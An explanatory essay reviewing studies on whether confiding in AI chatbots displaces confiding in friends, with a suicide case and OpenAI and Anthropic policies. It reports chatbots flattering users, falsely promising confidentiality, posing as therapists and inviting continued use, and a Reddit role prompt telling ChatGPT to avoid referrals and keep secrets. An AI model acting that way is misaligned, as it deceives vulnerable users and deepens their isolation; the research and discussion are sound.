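Still, an ordinary first-year student reduced loneliness more than a chatbot designed to be caring did, which should reassure anyone who thinks a good listener has to be skilled.

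Elizabeth Dunn, the trial's senior author, points out that students have many opportunities to meet people, and that AI companions could be more valuable to isolated people, such as some older adults. Some evidence supports this. *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (Osmonbekov, 2026) mentions a pilot programme in New York in which nearly 1,000 older adults talked to an AI chatbot and reported less loneliness.

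### A month of personal conversations

The largest trial, *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?* (Fréget, Reshef and Senik, 2026), found that personal conversations with AI made people lonelier. The researchers asked some of the French adults taking part to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI of their choice for 28 days, while the others carried on as usual. Compared with the others, those who talked to AI also became less satisfied with their lives and more depressed, and they ate more dinners alone.

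Osmonbekov reports that, among 12,365 participants, those asked to talk to AI also spent less time with friends and family. They still rated their conversations as pleasant. People can therefore enjoy confiding in a chatbot while their lives get slightly worse in ways they don't connect with it.

Before their study began, Fréget and colleagues described two possible outcomes in their *Pre-Analysis Plan* (2026). Talking to an AI might help people put their concerns into words and cope with them, which could make them more sociable. Or it might encourage rumination (dwelling on problems without resolving them) and replace time with other people. The results fit the second possibility better, but the researchers never saw the conversations, so they couldn't check whether people were ruminating.

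Fréget suggested to Osmonbekov that talking to an AI may sometimes prolong rumination or reinforce a grievance, leaving someone "slightly less inclined to go out". For example, someone who has spent half an hour explaining to a chatbot why a colleague was wrong may not want to have dinner with anyone.

A trial of this size can detect harm too small for most people to notice. It was planned to end with about 4,000 people in each group, enough to detect a difference of 0.06 standard deviations. The Canadian trial had about 99 students in each group and could reliably detect only differences of about 0.4 standard deviations or more. The two trials are therefore compatible, because talking to Sam could have made students a little lonelier without the researchers being able to tell.

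The French participants also differed from the woman with the scan because they had to find something personal to discuss every day, and some may have gone looking for problems. She already had one, and a single conversation on a bad night might help her even if 28 would not.

Participants also knew what the researchers had asked them to do, so some may have reported feeling worse because they disliked the task or had heard that chatbots make people lonely. That is a less convincing explanation for the extra dinners they ate alone, although they reported those themselves too.

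### Whether loneliness comes first

Studies of people who already use chatbots often find that those who confide most are worse off. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, surveyed 1,131 US adults who used Character.AI and analysed chat histories from 237 of them. The 11.8% who used it mainly for companionship reported lower well-being than the others. Within this group, those who disclosed more reported even lower well-being.

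More intensive users generally reported higher well-being, so the amount of use was not the problem in itself. Using a chatbot for companionship did not seem to make up for a lack of friends, however. People with small social networks tended to have lower well-being, and Zhang and colleagues found no evidence that companionship use weakened that link.

These correlations can't show that confiding in a chatbot lowers anyone's well-being. A man who moves to a city where he knows nobody might start telling a Character.AI companion how unhappy he is. A survey would record few friends, a lot of disclosure and low well-being, even if talking to the chatbot made him feel better. The well-being questionnaire also included questions about loneliness and social support, so having no friends nearby would directly lower his score. Zhang and colleagues found that people with smaller networks disclosed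 more to chatbots and were more likely to use them mainly for companionship, which is consistent with isolation leading to both the disclosure and the low well-being.

The chatbot could also be making him lonelier, if he stays in with it on evenings when he might have met someone. Both could be true if he turns to the chatbot because he is lonely and becomes lonelier as a result.

Studies that follow the same people over time help separate these possibilities but haven't settled the question. *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (2026) reports on more than 2,000 adults in four countries over 12 months. When a single question was used to measure emotional isolation, people who increased their social use of chatbots tended to become lonelier later. On a broader and more stable measure of social connection, people who felt less connected went on to use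 chatbots more, but chatbot use did not significantly predict how connected they felt later.

Dunn, who also worked on this study, gives more weight to the first result. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, she says that turning to AI for companionship can "potentially exacerbate feelings of loneliness". She is right to say "potentially", because the finding depends on which questionnaire one trusts. A divorce midway through the year could also have increased both a person's loneliness and their chatbot use.

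### Choosing one listener and getting the other

Confiding in a chatbot could affect a friendship by changing whom the person wants to tell next time. Shi and colleagues tested this in two of the experiments where people chose between an AI and another participant. After choosing, participants spent five minutes texting a partner about a recent emotional experience. The researchers assigned the partner at random, regardless of the participant's choice, and told participants whether it was an AI or a human. The AI was GPT-4o in one experiment and Claude Opus 4.6 in the other. Human and AI listeners had the same instructions to be supportive and empathetic.

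About two thirds of the 944 people in the final analysis chose the AI. Those who chose an AI and got one were the most satisfied with their conversation. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated their satisfaction 1.22 points higher than people who chose an AI but got a human, and 1.30 points higher than people who chose a human and got one. They also found their partner more empathetic and enjoyed the conversation more.

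People who wanted a human but got an AI were less impressed. They were slightly more satisfied than people with a human partner, but they did not find the AI significantly more empathetic or enjoy the conversation more. Shi and colleagues had a language model rate the empathy in the AI's replies, and it was the same whether or not the person had wanted an AI, so the replies don't explain the difference.

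This may help explain why Raveendhran and Foulk found an average advantage for AI. If most participants in such studies would have chosen an AI anyway, their good experiences will raise the overall average.

The woman with the scan chose ChatGPT, but if she would have preferred a friend and held back only to spare them, she has more in common with the people who wanted a human and got an AI than with the satisfied users. Worry about burdening others may lead many people to confide in a chatbot when they would rather talk to a friend.

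The experiments also show how people's expectations change once they have talked to someone. Participants rated their assigned partner before and after the conversation, on scales from 1 to 7:

| Partner | Change in how non-judgmental the partner seemed | Change in how emotionally supportive the partner seemed |
|---|---|---|
| AI | +0.52 | +1.07 |
| Human stranger | +1.23 | −0.15 (not statistically significant) |

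People found the human strangers much less judgmental than they had feared, by about one standard deviation on average (Cohen's d = 1.02). But people who had chosen a human got 0.69 points less emotional support than they had expected. This may be partly because the human listeners wrote about 15 words per turn, compared with about 57 for the AI.

Of the participants who had talked to an AI, 70.1% said they would choose an AI next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a human. Shi and colleagues emphasise that talking to an AI makes people more willing to choose one again.

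Talking to a human seems to have changed more people's preferences than talking to an AI did. Of the people assigned to an AI, 67.7% already preferred one before the conversation, so the overall share hardly changed. Among those assigned to a human, the share who preferred an AI fell from 62.2% to 45.5%.

The comparison is rough because the first question offered "another participant" and the second a "human stranger", and because every group had a conversation. The researchers also excluded more people from the human conversations, often because a partner had left or written very little, so those who remained may have had better conversations than usual. Even so, five minutes with a well-meaning stranger seems to have made quite a few people more willing to confide in a human.

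### A month of talking to ChatGPT

In a further study with OpenAI, Shi and colleagues looked for changes over a longer period. They asked participants to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days and analysed results from 981 people. Each participant was randomly assigned to one of three groups, which received prompts about personal subjects, received prompts about non-personal subjects, or could talk about anything.

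At the start and end, participants said whom they would choose for talking about personal issues. The share choosing AI rose from 25.4% to 31.9%, and the share choosing a human fell from 82.1% to 76.5%. These add up to more than 100% because people could choose both. The table shows that the change depended on what they had been talking about:

| Conversations with ChatGPT | Would choose AI, before and after | Would choose a human, before and after |
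|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% → 43.2% | 82.6% → 72.3% |
| Anything | 24.9% → 34.4% | 80.5% → 75.1% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% → 19.0% | 83.1% → 81.6% |

A month of non-personal conversations made almost no difference. The groups differed at the start, but the researchers adjusted for people's initial choices. Preference for AI rose significantly more in the first two groups than in the third. Preference for a human fell significantly more only in the group with personal prompts.

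The researchers also found that people were more likely to choose AI at the end if their conversations contained more validation of their feelings, or if they shared more problems. But someone who enjoys confiding in ChatGPT will describe more feelings, which gives it more to validate, so validation may not have caused the shift toward AI.

In the personal group, about one person in ten stopped naming a human as a listener they would choose, a shift large enough to take seriously. But nearly three quarters still named a human, and someone can add ChatGPT as a possible listener without dropping a friend.

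Shi and colleagues also acknowledge that they measured whom people said they would prefer to talk to, not whom they turned to. In a separate analysis of the same trial, the type of conversation had no significant effect on loneliness or on how much people socialised. That weakens the claim in their paper's summary that these choices progressively lead people away from human connection. But all the participants used ChatGPT, so the trial couldn't compare the effects of daily use with those of no use.

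In an experiment reported in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) had 625 active ChatGPT users give up AI assistants for either one day or fourteen. Compared with the one-day group, the fourteen-day group became less lonely, saw more people in person and spent more time socialising. The effect on loneliness was small, but it lasted at least two weeks after they started using AI again.

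Confiding probably wasn't the main reason, since 84.4% of participants used AI mostly for productivity. In written answers, people described asking others for help with tasks they would otherwise have given to AI. If the woman had asked the friend with the newborn for easy dinner ideas instead of asking ChatGPT, the two would have been in touch that evening. Her friend might then have asked how things were, and the woman might have mentioned the scan.

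This could also explain why, in the study with OpenAI, non-personal conversations did not change who anyone preferred to confide in. People who use ChatGPT only for recipes and emails may still want to confide in their friends, but have fewer occasions to.

### How sparing friends could become a habit

These findings suggest how someone could end up confiding in friends less and less without ever deciding to:

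1. The woman expects her news to burden her friends, so she tells ChatGPT.
2. She feels better and no longer needs to call anyone.
3. Because she doesn't call, she never learns how her friends would have reacted, so she still expects to burden them.
4. The next time something goes wrong, she has the same worry about her friends and a good memory of ChatGPT, so she tells ChatGPT again.

People avoided confiding in their friends long before chatbots existed. But someone who told nobody still felt bad, which might eventually have made them call a friend. Confiding in a chatbot could relieve that feeling and so remove the pressure to call.

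There is some evidence for most of these steps. Many people in the survey by Varadarajan and colleagues turned to AI to avoid burdening someone, and the experiments on immediate relief make it plausible that they felt better. The study with OpenAI supports the last step, since people who had personal conversations with ChatGPT became more willing to have them again.

The best evidence for the third step is that people correct their expectations after contact with someone. The strangers in the experiments by Shi and colleagues seemed much less judgmental after five minutes. In Zhao and Epley's laboratory task, people who received help lowered their estimate of the inconvenience. But the first result concerns judgment and the second a small favour, and both involved strangers. Nobody has tested whether people who tell a close friend bad news expect to be less of a burden the next time.

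Researchers haven't shown that feeling better after talking to a chatbot stops people from telling a friend something they would otherwise have told them, and this is the most important gap in the evidence. The French trial comes closest, because people who had daily personal conversations with AI saw less of their friends and family. But the trial didn't measure what people told their friends when they met, and someone can see a friend less often and still tell them everything important.

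The process also does little harm when the worry is accurate. If the friend with the newborn really can't cope with more bad news, a call would only confirm what the woman already believed. She would lose more by avoiding the other friend if that friend would have been glad to hear from her.

The friends might be able to interrupt the process. If one of them asks about the woman's family, she no longer has to decide whether to impose, and she may find out that her friend wants to know.

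### Chatbots as practice or overflow

More optimistically, a chatbot might help people prepare to talk to their friends. The woman might work out on a Tuesday night what frightens her most about the scan, then find it easier to explain to a friend on Saturday. She might also be calmer by then, and so less of a burden. Her friendships would lose nothing in that case, or if she told the chatbot only troubles that her friends would never have heard about anyway.

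The evidence for overflow comes mainly from when and why people use chatbots. Interviewees in Data & Society's *All the Lonely People* described talking to chatbots late at night, during insomnia, after a work meeting or before a date, mostly times when a friend would not have been listening. The participant in the study by Vecchione and colleagues deliberately used a chatbot for overflow, taking complaints to it in order to enjoy time with friends instead of venting. One of the Reddit users in *Emotional Support with Conversational AI* had kept everything private before turning to AI.

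*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) also found no overall effect on people's social health or relationships. This could be because people told the chatbots only what they would not have told their friends anyway, or because some people's friendships improved while others' suffered.

A conversation with a chatbot late at night may still replace one with a friend. Someone who lies awake at two in the morning with nobody to talk to may tell a friend about it at lunch, unless talking to the chatbot has already reduced the need to. Researchers haven't shown that the troubles people confide to chatbots at night are overflow, meaning troubles they would otherwise have told nobody.

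There is less evidence that chatbots serve as practice for talking to people. *General-Purpose LLM Chatbots as Informal Step-0 Support* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2025) pooled studies of how chatbot use affects people's connections with each other. In four experiments with a total of 174 participants, the average effect on outcomes such as loneliness and perceived support was positive and very large (d = 1.29). But the average depended heavily on which studies were included, and Wei and colleagues attribute the benefit to structured programmes built for the purpose. In surveys of 3,325 people, chatbot use had no significant association with these outcomes.

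Practicing with a chatbot benefits a friendship only if the person eventually talks to the friend, and none of the studies measured whether people went on to seek help or moved from a chatbot to a person. The French trial gives some reason to doubt that they do. Fréget and colleagues had considered that AI conversations might strengthen people's relationships, but found that people had more dinners alone. That result is an average, so some people may still have benefited, and nobody had asked the participants to use the AI to prepare for a conversation with a friend.

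One person can use a chatbot in all these ways. The woman might practise telling a friend about the scan, complain to ChatGPT about her boss when nobody else wants to listen, and gradually stop telling friends about her money worries because she has already told ChatGPT about them.

A trial could distinguish the three possibilities. Researchers would recruit people who have a trouble they haven't told anyone about and who can name a friend they might tell. Participants would rate how much they expect the news to burden that friend. Half would then discuss the trouble with a chatbot, while the other half would spend the same time on an unrelated task. Two weeks later, all participants would report whether they had told the friend and rate the expected burden again.

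If the chatbot replaces conversations with friends, people in the first group should be less likely than those in the second to have told the friend, and those who haven't should still expect to be as much of a burden as before. If it serves as practice for those conversations, the first group should be more likely to have told the friend. If people tell it only what they would have kept from the friend anyway, the two groups should be equally likely to have told the friend.

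## How an assistant should answer

Suppose the woman with the worrying scan eventually tells both friends. Four weeks later, the family is still waiting for a diagnosis, and she has called one friend or the other most evenings. One night she writes to ChatGPT instead: "I can't keep dumping this on my friends. You're the only one I can't wear out."

She may be partly right. After a month of calls her friends could well be tired, and a chatbot won't be. But "dumping" is a harsh word for telling friends about a sick father, and she seems to have decided to stop without asking either of them. An assistant could reply in at least four ways:

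| Reply | Example |
|---|---|
| Listening only | "Four weeks is a long time to be frightened. And now you're worrying about your friends as well as your dad." |
| Reassurance | "You could never burden me. I'm here whenever you need me." |
| Referral | "It sounds like you're going through a lot. A therapist or a helpline could give you the support you need." |
| Listening and a question | "Four weeks is a long time to be frightened, and now you're worrying about your friends too. Which of them are you most afraid of wearing out? Has she said something, or is it more of a feeling?" |

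The assistant could leave it there and only listen. This is kind, doesn't tell her what to do, and may be all she wants late at night. In the survey by Varadarajan and colleagues, people who more often found AI warm and appropriately validating also reported better outcomes, with a correlation of 0.36. But she will end the conversation with the same belief about her friends.

The referral changes the subject. She wrote about her friends, and being frightened for a sick father isn't a disorder. She could take the reply to mean that her troubles are too much for ordinary people. A referral would make more sense if she had said she could no longer sleep or work.

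### Why "you could never burden me" is poor comfort

The woman has said that she wears out her friends and that she can't wear out ChatGPT. As far as anyone knows, the second claim is true, but a reassuring reply that confirms it and ignores the first sounds like agreement with both. Similarly, if a guest fears she has outstayed her welcome next door and a neighbour tells her, "Well, you're always welcome here," the neighbour seems to agree that she has.

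If a friend tells the woman she could never be a burden, the woman learns that someone with limited time and energy is glad to hear from her. ChatGPT would be equally untroubled by anyone, so the same reassurance from it gives her no information about how people feel about her.

Taken literally, "You're the only one I can't wear out" means that the user wears out everybody else. According to the interpersonal theory of suicide, feeling like a burden is most dangerous when it extends to every important person in someone's life. Most people who write such a sentence are just tired and exaggerating, but a few may mean it, and the reassuring reply doesn't contradict them.

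An assistant can confirm what is true about itself without accepting the user's comparison with their friends. It could say, "It's true that I don't get tired, but that's because of what I am. We can't tell from that how your friends feel."

An assistant also shouldn't say "I'm sure your friends don't mind," because it has never met them. People tend to overestimate how much they inconvenience others, but the evidence comes mostly from small favours and single conversations, not from weeks of evening calls.

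### Asking about one person

A worry about one friend is easier to check than a worry about "my friends". The woman might answer that the friend with the newborn fell asleep during last night's call, which is good evidence that this friend needs a rest. Or she might say that neither friend has complained, but she feels she has had her share of their support. In that case she is guessing, and she could find out by asking them.

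Her answer may also show what kind of worry she has and what would help. If the friend is exhausted, the woman could call less often, or turn to a cousin who hasn't heard about the scan yet. If she is uncomfortable because she has done nothing for her friend in weeks, she could offer to mind the baby for an hour. If she doesn't know how her friend feels, the assistant could help her write a message such as "Still no news about Dad. Do you have the energy for ten minutes this week? It's fine if not."

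Varadarajan and colleagues similarly suggest that a chatbot could help someone identify a person they consider safe, draft a short request for support, ask whether that person is available, or rehearse saying something difficult. They add that the chatbot should not assume a relationship is safe, promise how the other person will respond, or treat reluctance as the user's failure. They recommend testing this approach but have not yet done so.

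Young people asked to design such a tool have come up with similar ideas. For *I Talked to an AI Chatbot, So What's Next?*, Liu and Ishfaq (2026) interviewed 17 US adults aged 20 to 25 with mild or moderate symptoms of anxiety or depression. Participants chose two of four situations to work on. One of the four was about someone who is struggling but afraid to tell a friend, relative or partner, partly for fear of becoming a burden. Participants then arranged cards on an online board to show what AI should do and what people should do.

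When preparing to talk to someone, participants wanted AI to help them sort out their thoughts, choose their words and practise. One had already used AI to prepare for talking to a person whose reactions were hard to predict. He described how their conversations usually went, then asked for wording that would not provoke the person and for a way "to disengage" if necessary. Others wanted something to bring to the conversation, such as information that would help the listener recognise what the participant was going through.

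Liu and Ishfaq told participants that the person in the situation wanted AI's help in deciding whether to speak up and what to say, and was not looking to it for comfort. Their interviews therefore don't show that people prefer this help to comfort. The interviews are more useful for showing what preparation might involve.

If the assistant asks the question about one friend every time the woman mentions her father, she will stop mentioning him. Asking once is usually enough, and if she says she only wants to complain tonight, the assistant should let her.

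### What people did after AI suggested someone

Varadarajan and colleagues asked their 202 participants how often AI had behaved in each of fifteen ways and what had happened during or after their conversations. About 85% had received a suggestion to contact a friend, relative, peer or community support, and about 89% a suggestion to seek professional or crisis support. Most of those who had received each suggestion thought AI should make it (73.7% and 80.3%). Only the suggestion of a friend, relative or peer had a clear link with what people said they did next:

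| What AI suggested | What the participant reported doing | Odds ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friend, relative or peer | Contacting a trusted person | 2.00 | 1.34 to 3.49 |
| Professional or crisis support | Contacting a trusted person | 0.91 | 0.59 to 1.39 |
| Professional or crisis support | Contacting a professional | 1.09 | 0.66 to 1.86 |

An odds ratio of 1 means no link, and a ratio of 2 means the odds double. If 25 people in 100 contact someone, the odds are 25 to 75, or one to three. Doubling them gives two to three, which is 40 people in 100.

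Contacting a professional was more strongly associated with a suggestion to talk to a friend, relative or peer than with a suggestion to see a professional. This may be because a friend can help someone find a therapist or go with them to a first appointment.

These are correlations between things people remembered from the past year, and they could arise even if the suggestions had no effect. An AI is more likely to suggest calling a sister if the user often mentions her, and that user was probably going to call her anyway, while the AI has no one to suggest to a user who has nobody. People who made a call may also be more likely to remember that AI had recommended it.

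The lack of a detectable link for professional referrals doesn't prove that they are useless, either. The interval for contacting a professional runs from 0.66 to 1.86, so referrals could be linked to a moderate decrease or a considerable increase in contact. Most participants were also in therapy or taking medication, so they would have learned nothing new from a suggestion to seek professional help. Already being in therapy was the strongest predictor of contacting a professional, with an odds ratio of 2.33.

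A trial could settle the matter by randomly assigning people with ordinary troubles to one of three assistants. One would only listen, one would refer them to a professional, and one would ask about a particular person in their life. Researchers would record whom participants contacted over the next week and whether they were glad they had. Until someone runs such a trial, the survey gives a modest reason to prefer mentioning a particular person over a standard referral.

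### Replies that went with reliance

In the same survey, three kinds of AI behaviour had the strongest links with reliance, meaning use that people found hard to stop or felt unable to do without:

| What AI did | Had experienced it | Of those, thought AI should do it | Correlation with reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acted like a human therapist | 83.7% | 33.9% | 0.33 |
| Promised confidentiality | 47.5% | 69.9% | 0.28 |
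| Encouraged the person to keep talking to it | 77.2% | 33.3% | 0.24 |

The second half of the reassuring reply, "I'm here whenever you need me", is a mild example of the last of these. Varadarajan and colleagues note that their results don't show such replies cause reliance. Someone who already depends on a chatbot may ask it to act as a therapist, and someone who talks to it for hours gives it more chances to invite another message. The correlations are also fairly weak.

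Even so, leaving out such invitations does little harm, because the woman already knows where to find ChatGPT. Promises of confidentiality are a harder case because most people who had received one approved of it. They probably wanted the conversation to be private, but they might not approve of a promise that the assistant can't keep.

Participants rated honesty about uncertainty and limitations as the most important of seven qualities in AI emotional support, at 4.46 out of 5. Openness about the limits of privacy came second at 4.34, respectful pushback scored 4.21, and emotional warmth came last.

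Warmth still scored 3.99, so people did think it mattered. They may have taken it for granted, since 97.5% had found AI warm at least occasionally. Honest disagreement may be harder to find. Nearly three quarters had known AI to agree with everything or say only what they wanted to hear, and more than two thirds of those people said it should not. People can also say they value honesty in a questionnaire but resent it when they are upset and confiding in a chatbot.

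An assistant can be kind while honestly telling the woman that her friends may be tired, that she can't know until she asks, and that they could be tired without wanting her to stop calling.

### When the person may be thinking about suicide

The woman's message gives no clear sign that she is in danger. If she wrote that everyone would be better off without her, or that she couldn't see the point of going on, the assistant should ask directly whether she is thinking about suicide before asking which friend is most tired.

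People who have been close to suicide want different responses from a chatbot than other people do. Varadarajan and colleagues asked participants to rank six replies to someone who tells a chatbot that they are thinking about killing themselves and partly want to. Three of the replies involved outside help: showing crisis resources at once, acknowledging the person and then showing resources, or connecting them to a human immediately. The other three continued the conversation: asking a few questions before giving tailored resources, asking what kind of help the person wants while staying in the conversation, or continuing to talk unless the person asks for resources or immediate danger becomes clear.

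Acknowledging the person and then showing resources ranked highest. Opinion was most divided on immediately connecting them to a human, which 21.8% ranked first and 24.8% ranked last.

The researchers then calculated how far each person favoured outside help over conversation, on a scale from −3 to +3. The average was +1.30 among people who had not had suicidal thoughts in the past year and +0.54 among those who had. People with at least two signs of high risk averaged +0.07, which means that as a group they had almost no preference between the two approaches.

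These rankings suggest that a helpline number alone may not persuade the people who most need to call it, and that an assistant should also ask what makes calling difficult. They don't show which reply keeps people safe, because someone may dislike the reply that would protect them best, and participants were judging an imaginary message, not receiving a reply during a crisis. Someone in immediate danger needs emergency help even if they would rather keep chatting.

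Sophie Rottenberg's death shows that a person can receive sensible referrals and still tell no one. Rottenberg, an American health policy analyst, died by suicide in February 2025 at 29. Her mother, the journalist Laura Reiley, wrote about her that August in an essay for *The New York Times*. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) reports that Rottenberg had been living with her parents, saw a therapist and had a best friend. None of them knew how bad things were, including her father, a psychologist who studies depression and has had it himself.

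Reiley's daughter had confided in ChatGPT, using a prompt from Reddit that made it act as a therapist called Harry. The prompt also included instructions not to refer her to professionals and to keep everything private, according to WKBW, a television station in Buffalo. ChatGPT still suggested professional help and emergency contacts, and gave her the number for the US suicide and crisis line, 988. Reiley thinks her daughter found the advice easy to ignore, probably because so much of it came as bullet points.

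In the excerpt of *What My Daughter Told ChatGPT Before She Took Her Life* (2025) on the blog Up@dawn 2.0, Reiley acknowledges that the chatbot said many of the right things. She writes that it did not kill her daughter but "catered to Sophie's impulse to hide the worst" and to shield other people from it.

The psychologist Ursula Whiteside, who runs a non-profit for people with suicidal thoughts, read the conversations for NPR. She thought ChatGPT should have explored why Rottenberg didn't want to tell her therapist or anyone else, and that it had missed chances to help Rottenberg find the words to tell her therapist or parents.

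Reiley and Whiteside both believe shame was partly why she stayed silent. Reiley describes a successful woman who saw falling apart as evidence of failure. An assistant that assumed she was only protecting her family would have missed the shame, and telling her that her parents wanted to help might not have been enough.

Reiley believes that without the chatbot, her daughter would have shown more of her distress to the people close to her and might still be alive. Nobody can establish that from one case, and people hid suicidal thoughts from their families long before ChatGPT. But the conversations show that a chatbot can recommend the right kinds of help without finding out why someone isn't using them.

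### What OpenAI and Anthropic tell their models

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 2025 version), a public document describing how its models should behave, contains a rule called "Respect real-world ties". The rule forbids any relationship with the user that undermines their capacity or desire for human relationships. Neither users nor app developers can override it.

In one of the document's examples, which is close to the woman's message, a user feels like giving up on friends who never understand. OpenAI's approved reply expresses sympathy, says that friends who don't understand right away may still care, and asks whether the user has thought about telling them how they feel. The forbidden reply agrees that people let you down and suggests relying on "what you already have here with me". By this standard, the chatbot would respond well to the woman by listening and asking a question. "You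 could never burden me" is much milder than the forbidden reply, but like that reply, it makes the chatbot look better than her friends.

The document also has mental health guidance that users can override. The assistant should help users feel heard and, when appropriate, gently encourage them to seek more support. It should not offer unrealistic reassurance or pretend to know what they are going through. OpenAI rejects one reply to a suicidal user because it begins by saying that the assistant is not a therapist and then tells the user to find one. In the approved reply, the assistant first responds to the user's pain, then suggests talking to someone they trust and gives crisis numbers.

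OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes the company's approach to dependence on ChatGPT. OpenAI was concerned about people who become exclusively attached to the model at the expense of their relationships, wellbeing or obligations, and it added this problem to its standard safety tests for new models. It estimated that about 0.15% of weekly users showed signs of heightened attachment.

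In a sample conversation, a user says they like talking to AI more than to real people. The chatbot replies that it is there to add to what people give the user, not to replace them, and asks what makes talking to it easier. That is a good question for someone worried about wearing out her friends. But the reply also offers to be there "anytime", and Varadarajan and colleagues advise against promising to always be there.

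OpenAI reported that an updated version of GPT-5 followed the company's rules in 97% of difficult test conversations about emotional reliance, up from 50% for the previous version. The test assessed only the replies, so it couldn't show whether users went on to see more of their friends. The clinicians who helped assess replies on mental health, suicide and reliance agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time, so even experts often disagree about what a good reply is.

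OpenAI's August 2026 update to the Model Spec added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits", according to the company's *Model Release Notes*. OpenAI also says it intends to optimise replies for the user's benefit, not for revenue or for time on the site that does the user no good. An assistant that follows this policy has no reason to end every reply by inviting another message.

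Anthropic relies more on judgment than on separate rules. In its January 2026 announcement of Claude's constitution, Anthropic wrote that models need to understand why it wants them to behave in certain ways. It wants Claude to speak frankly, care about users, and treat them as "intelligent adults capable of deciding what is good for them". The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that Anthropic gives "Always recommend professional help when discussing emotional topics" as an example of a rule that can backfire. A Claude model following this approach should therefore not automatically tell the woman to see a therapist.

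In conversations about suicide and self-harm, Anthropic wants Claude to respond with compassion and, where possible, point people to helplines, professionals, or trusted friends and family.

Both companies describe how they intend their models to behave, and both acknowledge that the models don't always behave that way. Neither company's instructions make clear how often a model should bring up friends, or what it should do when the user has good reason not to call them.

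### The case against steering people to friends

The simplest objection is that the woman didn't ask for advice about her friends. She has known them for years, and ChatGPT has only her side of the story. If she has decided to spare them her problems for a week, an assistant that keeps bringing them up treats a considerate decision as a problem to fix. She may also feel that the one listener she thought she could talk to freely is trying to get rid of her.

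This is a good argument against pressing her, but a weaker one against asking once. A question leaves the decision with her, and her answer may show that she is right. If she says her friend has asked for a break from talking about illness, the assistant should support her in respecting that, and could ask whether there is anyone else she would like support from.

Respecting someone's wishes is harder when they ask an assistant never to mention other people. Rottenberg's prompt reportedly asked it not to mention professionals. An adult can reasonably want an evening without suggestions to talk to someone else. But if the person begins to talk about suicide months later, that earlier instruction shouldn't stop the assistant from mentioning help.

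Some families are unsafe. A teenager who says that telling his father would only make things worse may mean that his father worries too much, or that his father hits him. An assistant that asks "Have you thought about talking to your family?" ignores the difference. It is safer to ask whether there is anyone he feels safe with, and to accept it if he says no. If someone at home is violent, the assistant should not encourage the teenager to confide in that person, and should suggest help that doesn't depend on the family.

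A friend or relative may also really be worn out. A man with depression might have a wife who already works, looks after their children and sits up with him at night. Sending him back to her for more support could harm them both. He may need a second listener or a professional, and a referral could ease the burden on his wife, who may need support of her own.

Some people fear what will happen if they tell a professional. One survey participant worried that nobody would care for their husband, who had Alzheimer's disease, if they went into hospital. Just repeating a helpline number doesn't address that fear. Varadarajan and colleagues suggest asking what makes human contact difficult and explaining what a proposed contact would involve. It might also help this participant to work out who could stay with their husband for a night.

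Others have nobody to call. One participant in the study by Vecchione and colleagues said, "I actually do wish I had somebody to talk this through, but I don't." A cheerful suggestion to reach out to a friend could be painful for someone like this. In the survey by Varadarajan and colleagues, 16.3% agreed that AI was the only support they used for their mental health. Of these, 70% had had suicidal thoughts in the past year, and 70% were not in professional care. An assistant should find out whether someone has a friend to call before suggesting it. For someone who doesn't, a peer support group may be a more realistic place to start.

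Finally, reaching out takes work, and Liu and Ishfaq list shifting such work onto users as one of the risks of AI support. A person who is already exhausted may have to choose a friend, write a message and prepare for the answer. An assistant can reduce this work by drafting the message or by suggesting something smaller, such as asking a friend to go for a walk without mentioning the scan.

These objections are reasons to just listen on some nights, to let the person decide whom to tell, and to drop the subject when a relationship is unsafe. None of them supports saying "you could never burden me". Listening and asking a single question still seems the best reply to this message, because the woman brought up her friends herself and two of them have been willing to listen.

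### What an assistant can truthfully say about itself

The woman's message is also about ChatGPT, and she may want to know whether she is right about it. An honest answer would cover whether ChatGPT gets tired, remembers what she tells it, keeps it private and cares about her.

An assistant can say that what a user tells it tonight won't leave it tired tomorrow. It shouldn't say that it will always be there, because the user could reach a usage limit, the service could fail, or the company could replace the model with one that replies differently.

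Long conversations can also make a model's replies worse, even though the model doesn't get tired. When Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025, it responded appropriately to 98.6% of single messages that showed a clear risk of suicide or self-harm, but in only 86% of longer conversations on these subjects. The longer conversations included less clear-cut situations, so length may not explain the whole difference.

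What a chatbot remembers depends on the product and its settings. According to OpenAI, when a ChatGPT conversation grows too long for the model to process, the system keeps the newest and most relevant parts. The user may not know which parts have been dropped, and forgetting can hurt them. One participant in the survey by Varadarajan and colleagues said that ChatGPT often forgot what they had told it, "and then (they) feel worse too". An assistant could say, "I may lose track of things you told me earlier. If I get something wrong about your dad, please correct me." It should promise to remember a scan the user has mentioned only if it has saved that information and will be able to use it.

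An assistant should take the most care with questions about privacy, because it is easy to offer a comforting answer such as "This stays between us," which is untrue if a company's systems or staff can read the conversation. For example, Anthropic uses a small AI model to scan chats on Claude.ai for signs of suicide or self-harm, and when it finds them, a banner directs the user to human support. Vecchione and colleagues found that people expected more privacy from chatbots than the law guarantees.

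Even "I won't tell your friends" could be false, because an optional ChatGPT feature can alert someone the user has named and who has agreed to the role. According to NPR, OpenAI introduced the feature, called Trusted Contact, in May 2026. If the user talks about suicide or self-harm, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact and suggests ways to start a conversation with them. A small team of trained people then reviews the situation. If they see a serious safety concern, the contact receives a brief message that gives the general reason and encourages them to check in, but includes nothing from the chat.

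The feature could help someone who wants a friend to know but can't bring themselves to start the conversation. Holly Wilcox, who directs a suicide prevention centre at Johns Hopkins University, calls it a small step in the right direction. She told NPR that people can avoid it by using another account, and that it could add stress if the person they choose doesn't accept. Someone who fears being a burden might take an unanswered invitation as proof that they are one.

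If the woman asks who can see what she writes, the assistant should tell her what it knows about the company's practice and her settings, and say where it is unsure. It could add that the conversation will be just as useful if she leaves out her father's name and the hospital's.

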